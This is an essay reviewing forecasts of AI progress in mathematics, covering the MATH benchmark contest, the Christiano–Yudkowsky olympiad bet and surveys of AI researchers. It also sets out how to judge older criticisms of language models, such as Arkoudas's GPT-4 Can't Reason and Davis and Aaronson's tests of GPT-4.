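In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH dataset. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, whose research group had released the dataset, started a contest to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accuracy, predicted 12.7% for 2022 and just over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, as he reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

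That result came out on 30 June 2022, the deadline for that year's forecasts. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022. They would still have badly underestimated the pace of progress, since the score they expected in 2025 arrived three years early.

Steinhardt doubted that carelessness explained the error. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score. Even for that year, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

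In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023. The score turned out to be 69.6%, and he had given a 59% chance that it would be higher, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The rules affected this outcome too. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper that reported the 69.6%, also reported 78%, but that result used training data the contest did not allow. GPT-4's 84.3% came too late, in August 2023, and relied on running code, which the rules also excluded.

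### Odds on an olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Christiano later set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

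OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The wording left some room for dispute, because Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted the AI to exist before the contest. The two forecasters had also taken their rules from an official challenge that required a publicly released model, and neither company had released one. A prediction market on the question still resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

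Christiano had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. The gold-medal models of 2025 all failed to solve problem 6. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems scored full marks in July 2026, after his forecast period had ended.

Other forecasters had also thought a gold medal unlikely. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) put the probability at 2.3% and subject experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

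### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Christiano's 8% scores (0.08 − 1)², or about 0.85.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Score if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
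| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky did best of the four, but he too would have scored better by saying 50%. A single score proves little, though, and judging a forecaster requires the average over many questions. Suppose someone gives an 8% chance to each of 100 events, and eight of them happen. Those eight forecasts score 0.846 each and the other 92 score 0.006 each, for an excellent average of about 0.07. The olympiad could have been an event like one of those eight. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calculated the average score for AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 and got 0.21, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

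### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each task got about 250 estimates of when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks were mathematical:

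| Task | Even chance of being feasible | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | within ten years | done in 2025, without a time limit |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | in 22 years, about 2045 | partly done |
| Solve one of a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans" | in 27 years, about 2050 | done in September 2026 |

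DeepSeek's model beat the best human score on the 2024 Putnam by 28 points. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that a Lean-based system solved all 12 problems on the December 2025 exam, eight of them within the exam time. The best student scored 110 out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, so the best student was still ahead under the exam's time limit, although the survey question did not mention one.

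The Millennium forecast was the furthest off. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, three years after the survey rather than the forecast 27. The proof reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). The Riemann proof would not satisfy the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided the model for months.

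The researchers had expected AI to produce publishable theorems about five years before it solved a Millennium problem. The reverse happened, probably because the forecasting question about theorems required the AI to think of them as well as prove them. Models have proved results that a top journal would accept, but people chose nearly all the problems.

The survey's dates are rough. Half the respondents named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. On a question about machines outperforming people at every task, this difference in wording alone changed the answer from 17 years to 34. But the survey's forecast of 27 years for a Millennium problem would have been far too long even if halved.

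### Tao, Litt and Buzzard

In 2023 Terence Tao wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, used properly, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He gave no probability, and people can disagree about what makes a co-author trustworthy. By late 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, and a mathematician could rely on a model's proof if Lean had checked it. Relying on a model's work without such a check was still risky, as the poor citations in First Proof's third batch show. Tao's timing was about right if "used properly" includes checking the work.

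In April 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would soon be able to "solve thousands of problems at once" and study the results statistically. Within six months OpenAI had given one model about 4,000 problems.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, an AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, using up to $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed guidance. Litt would be the judge. He offered odds of 3 to 1, risking three dollars to win one, so he presumably thought the AI's chance of success was below 25%.

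That July, after the olympiad gold medals, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later. But Litt was warning against reading too much into the olympiad results, and he added that some or all of the obstacles to AI research might soon disappear.

In February 2026, three months before a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes his explanation that he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

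In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, since this takes hundreds of steps and models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. His remark was soon outdated. In August, an internal Claude model proved the result about the six-dimensional sphere in about 120 pages, and the Riemann proof followed in November, at about 60,000 pages. Buzzard was describing the models of the time, not predicting what later ones would do, so at most he misjudged what they could already do. He also called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, and there is still little evidence that they have become good at it.

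### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Sceptics were not the only ones to get the timing wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such forecasts, found that most of those it checked about 2025 had overestimated progress. It notes that people who publish short-term forecasts tend to be the ones who expect a lot. The forecasts it collected include these three about mathematics:

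- In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36.
- Also in 2024, Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 dollars that by the end of 2025 his company would have an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. It did not.
- In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. In 2026 models did prove theorems that would have made a mathematician famous, but whether that makes them world-class mathematicians depends on how much of the job one counts.

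McLau's forecast failed, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came only about eight months after his deadline. In the survey, the date given for a 50% chance of such a result was about 24 years too late.

Even OpenAI, which had good commercial reasons to promise a lot, underestimated what its models would soon do in mathematics. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but its model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

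### What a missed forecast shows

A missed forecast counts against an argument only if the argument led to the forecast. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

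Christiano agreed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a gold medal, because Yudkowsky's 16% forecast was twice Christiano's 8% and one bit stands for a factor of two. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have received only an eighth of a bit, since his 92% forecast for that outcome was barely higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. On this measure, Yudkowsky's success was a modest reason to trust his wider views more.

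An accurate forecast can also rest on partly mistaken reasons. When Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning for the 2023 MATH score, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

Litt was wrong about speed, but his view of mathematics does not depend on it. He imagines a library containing every possible proof, and thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and start reading. "The job now is to try to understand things," he told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. By contrast, the argument that a language model can never prove a hard theorem is refuted by one such proof, no matter when it comes.

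A good short-term record is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on early questions and their views on long-term risks. Participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

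Most of the careful forecasts about AI and mathematics were too pessimistic, and later forecasters should take that into account. These errors are not fully independent, because anyone who did not foresee reasoning models would probably have underestimated progress on both the olympiad and open problems.

### Forecasts still open

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, calls this prediction irresponsible and worries about its effect on young mathematicians. He argues that solving famous problems does not show that models can invent concepts. For example, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of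 degree five, but Évariste Galois later explained why through the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman asks what measure of error a machine could have minimised to discover algebra or calculus.

The record of past forecasts does not settle their disagreement. Forecasters mostly underestimated models on tasks where someone can quickly check the result, and judging whether a definition is good takes longer.

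Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar forecast with a clearer date. In 2025 he thought AI was probably three to five years from being able to come up with "a new Riemann hypothesis", which would be between 2028 and 2030. In early 2026, Litt expected that in five years he would be doing the best work of his life with the help of AI.

Complexity theorists disagree about P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. The problem asks whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, a colouring of a network is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a colouring for every network that has one. Most experts believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

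On 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow repeated his old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." A proof in Fortnow's lifetime would show that he was wrong, but Aaronson gave no date by which to judge his forecast.

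## How to read a criticism written about an older model

Forecasts usually come with a date after which people can judge them. Most criticisms of language models have no such date, so anyone who comes across a paper or essay from 2023 or 2024 has to work out how much of it still applies. Five questions help:

1. Which model, tools and prompts did the author test? In 2023, GPT-4's score on the MATH dataset could be 42% or 84%, depending on the setup. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, advises readers to treat all such results as rough estimates.
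2. Did the author report a failure or infer a limit? Only a claimed limit covers models that nobody had built yet.
3. Which premise leads from the failure to the limit? LeCun's argument about multiplying errors, for example, needed the premise that a model never recovers from a mistake.
4. Has anyone run the same test again? If so, could the newer model have seen the answers?
5. Does the system that later succeeded belong to the kind the author was writing about? A model that runs programs may refute a claim about all AI systems, but not a claim about networks working alone.

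### *GPT-4 Can't Reason*

Konstantine Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, gave GPT-4 21 problems, most of which he had made up. He altered the others so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. By his account GPT-4 solved none of them. These are some of its failures:

- Asked to pick two numbers in a given range and multiply them, it chose 1405 and 1421 and answered 1,996,025. The product is 1,996,505.
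- Asked how many selections from a list of 11 numbers add up to 37, it answered four. All the numbers were even, so there are none. When Arkoudas asked to see the four selections, one of them was 2 and 35, although 35 was not on the list.
- Asked to colour a network of six points so that no connected points match, it failed with two colours, which is impossible, and then with three, which is easy. The points form three unconnected pairs, and each pair can have its own colour.
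- Mable had a measurable heart rate at 9 AM and blood pressure at 7 PM, and died at 11 PM. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that nobody could say for certain.

One of the logic problems called for a counterexample. "All whole numbers are even" and "all whole numbers are odd" are both false, so each is true exactly when the other is, but it does not follow that a particular number is even exactly when it is odd. GPT-4 offered a purported proof that this kind of inference always works. When Arkoudas asked about the faulty step, GPT-4 acknowledged the error and then repeated it.

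Arkoudas tested GPT-4 in conversation, and readers complained that he had not said which version he used. He concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", which is a claim about a limit, but only for one model. He thought it implausible that a system based on a language model would ever reason as well as an average engineer, but he considered this an empirical question to be settled by testing each system. Others were less careful. The title of a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *LLMs can't reason?*, extended the claim to all language models, though with a question mark, and the first commenter wrote, "It's true they can't reason".

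Arkoudas's inference from 21 failures to "utterly incapable" depends on a comparison with people. He argued that someone who kept making these mistakes under questioning would lack basic concepts such as logical consequence, and that other impressive answers from that person would only make him suspect memorisation or cheating. He applied the same standard to GPT-4. But a model may fail in a different pattern from a person, so an error that would show a student lacks a concept doesn't necessarily show the same about a model.

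Arkoudas also expected people to accuse him of picking only the failures. He replied that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car does not care how well inflated the other three are. This is a good defence of his claim that GPT-4 was too unreliable for engineering or medicine. It does not defend his stronger claim that GPT-4 could not reason, because a model that reasoned well on most problems and badly on these 21 would have produced the same evidence.

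### Reruns of the 21 problems

Readers on the forum Hacker News tried some of the problems on GPT-4 that same month. A user called owenversteeg tried six, and GPT-4 got the first five right and failed the sixth. Another reader asked it ten times to count the 27 negation signs in front of a formula, and it was right three times. A third asked the question about Mable twice. The first time, GPT-4 answered that it had no information about noon. The second time, the instructions described it as an assistant "who is good at reasoning", and it inferred that she was alive.

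These trials were informal, and OpenAI was changing the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Another reader slightly changed several of the problems and reported that GPT-4 got them all wrong. Still, the failures were not as consistent as they would need to be to support Arkoudas's conclusion. He had tried most of his problems in only one conversation each, though he said that the errors tended to recur.

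No one appears to have published a rerun of all 21 problems on a later model. A rerun should change the wording and the numbers, because the originals have been online since 2023. A reader gave similar advice in the discussion of *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, after GPT-4 solved puzzles that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had published as examples of their failures.

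Arkoudas's definition of reasoning helps to judge what has changed, even without rerunning his tests on newer models. He defined reasoning as making and justifying arguments, and focused on deductive arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Models have since solved open problems with deductive proofs that Lean has checked line by line. By his definition, those models can reason, whether or not GPT-4 could.

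One of his conclusions has held up well. He wrote that if models kept improving, proof checking would become more important, either because models would have to write their reasoning in a formal language or because developers would train other models to check prose. Both have happened. Models now write proofs in the formal language Lean, and DeepSeek has trained a verifier to check proofs written in prose.

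### Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems

In the same month, Davis and Aaronson (2023) reported a larger test in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* and drew much narrower conclusions. They wrote 105 science and mathematics problems and gave them to GPT-4 with either Wolfram Alpha or a tool for running code. They dated every experiment because AI was changing so quickly. OpenAI released the code tool while they were testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, and they ran the problems again with the new tool.

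GPT-4 could calculate the chance that a random point in a 100-dimensional box with sides of length 100 lies within 1 of the boundary, which is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But it could not work out that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan might live 100 miles apart, which is possible because the lake is so long. Davis and Aaronson noted that the systems solved some problems hard for capable students and failed others easy for an average school pupil. This unevenness weakens Arkoudas's comparison with people.

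They also found many "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 did not phrase a problem in a way that got a useful answer from the plug-in. But they said their problems were too few and too arbitrary to support broad conclusions. They wrote that even if one system had solved every problem and the other none, this would hardly show that the first was better in general. They did not infer a general limit from these failures, so later progress cannot refute their findings.

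Davis ran the same problems on o1-preview in 2024. The table gives the number of completely correct answers, from *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*:

| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with code, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 calculations on arbitrary topics | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 questions that need no calculation | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| 20 calculations of more natural interest | 13 | 12 | 18 |
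| All 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The problems and answers had been public for a year by then, though Davis doubted that this made much difference. The 48 also includes nine questions that he did not put to o1-preview. Twelve questions asked whether three cities lie in clockwise order, and after the model had answered three of them with a reliable formula, he assumed that it would get the other nine right. Neither point comes close to explaining a rise from 53 to 90.

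### Old failures that persist

An old criticism can also still apply to newer models. Davis and Aaronson found in 2023 that GPT-4 was weak at problems that people solve by picturing them, and most of o1-preview's errors a year later were on problems of this kind. For example, it correctly described what an astronaut on the near side of the moon would see during an eclipse, but gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the Earth.

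Every system that Davis tried over two years failed the same problem. A satellite that orbits over the poles passes directly above a point at 40° north, heading south. The question is when it will next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40° north, which is a flat slice through the Earth parallel to the equator. The satellite is about 24,000 kilometres up, so it does not reach the plane until it is above about 8° north, roughly 80 minutes later. GPT-4 misunderstood the question with both plug-ins in 2023. In 2024, o1-preview confused the plane with the latitude, as did all three versions of ChatGPT that Davis tested in June 2025.

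*A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) describes that last test, on which the models otherwise did well. Davis, who calls himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", had tried to write problems that a good mathematics student could solve but that would confuse a language model. The best version, o4-mini with web search, still scored about 83%. He concluded that it would now take a lot of work to collect many problems of this kind that the model gets wrong. Most of the scores in the 2023 paper were out of date by then, but its criticism about the satellite still held.

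Arithmetic errors can also recur. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that o3, given a prompt with misleading associations, worked out that it had to add 34,825 and 6,071 but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. This was a single trial, so it shows only that such an error was still possible.

Criticisms of how people test models may remain valid longer than criticisms of the models. Arkoudas complained that most tests of reasoning used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer correctly for the wrong reasons. Only a person reading the explanation, Arkoudas argued, could detect this. Three years later, mathematicians who read the solutions to FrontierMath problems found correct answers that rested on unproved assumptions.

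### Whether tools vindicate the critics

People disagree most about the last of the five questions. Marcus has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In his 2025 Communications of the ACM article *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he cited Apple's Tower of Hanoi study as evidence that even reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on. The same year, he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated his approach, because they did better when they could run code.

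In a forum thread about that essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called this a surrender, writing that if giving a language model a Python interpreter counts as a victory for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. But Marcus has a consistent reason for wanting such tools. In a passage that Willison quotes, he says he has always wanted AI to combine the strengths of people with those of machines, and has no interest in a general AI that cannot do arithmetic.

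A model's success with tools can support or undermine an early criticism, depending on what the critic said about tools. Kambhampati recommended an outside verifier, and AI companies now use Lean in that role. Arkoudas doubted that tools would help much, because the model would have to choose the right tool, judge whether the tool could solve the problem in one go, and translate the problem into the tool's language and the result back. Harder problems would need a plan with many such steps, and "planning itself requires reasoning". If he was right that using tools well requires reasoning, models' current success with Python and Lean is evidence against the broad claim that language models cannot reason.

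Testing a model with and without its tools gives an estimate of how much they contribute. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68 of the Leipzig questions without code and 90 with it, so code accounted for at most about a quarter of its correct answers. A Python interpreter alone would have answered none, because it needs the model to write the programs.

Models produced some results by reasoning in ordinary language alone. OpenAI's gold-medal model at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked without tools or internet access, according to the newsletter GenAI Works. For the ten results of August 2026, the model found the arguments before it wrote the Lean versions, according to the announcement quoted in *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, so Lean only confirmed those proofs.

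Marcus could still point out that developers train reasoning models with the help of programs that mark answers by fixed rules, so a model that works alone in an olympiad may owe much of its skill to those programs. This supports the critics who said that predicting text would not be enough, but not those who expected a separate, rule-following system to do the reasoning, because the trained network proposes the steps.

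### How far success in mathematics carries over

The role of checking in training is also Marcus's main reason to doubt that other fields will see the same progress. *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (Marcus, August 2026) argues that the model succeeded because outside tools can verify answers in mathematics and create new practice material. A program can produce and mark as many equations as a developer wants, but no program can mark a military strategy in the same way. Marcus compares the model to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed as a tool for treating cancer. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that his argument also covers cancer research and most real-world decisions.

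*Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* replies that a lot of other work can be checked too, including much of AI research. For example, someone trying to speed up a program can measure whether it runs faster. So how well Marcus's objection applies to a job depends on how much of that job can be tested quickly and reliably.

Models have improved at some tasks outside mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to explore, work out how things behave and discover the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But a program can check whether the model has reached the goal, so this score does little to predict how well models will do work that only people can judge.

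A critic who treats Marcus's point as a limit on what language models can do must also assume that developers can train models well only on tasks that a program can mark. DeepSeek's proof verifier counts against this assumption, since it learned from mathematicians' marks. But mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof has a fatal flaw, and people who judge a strategy or a research plan may agree much less.
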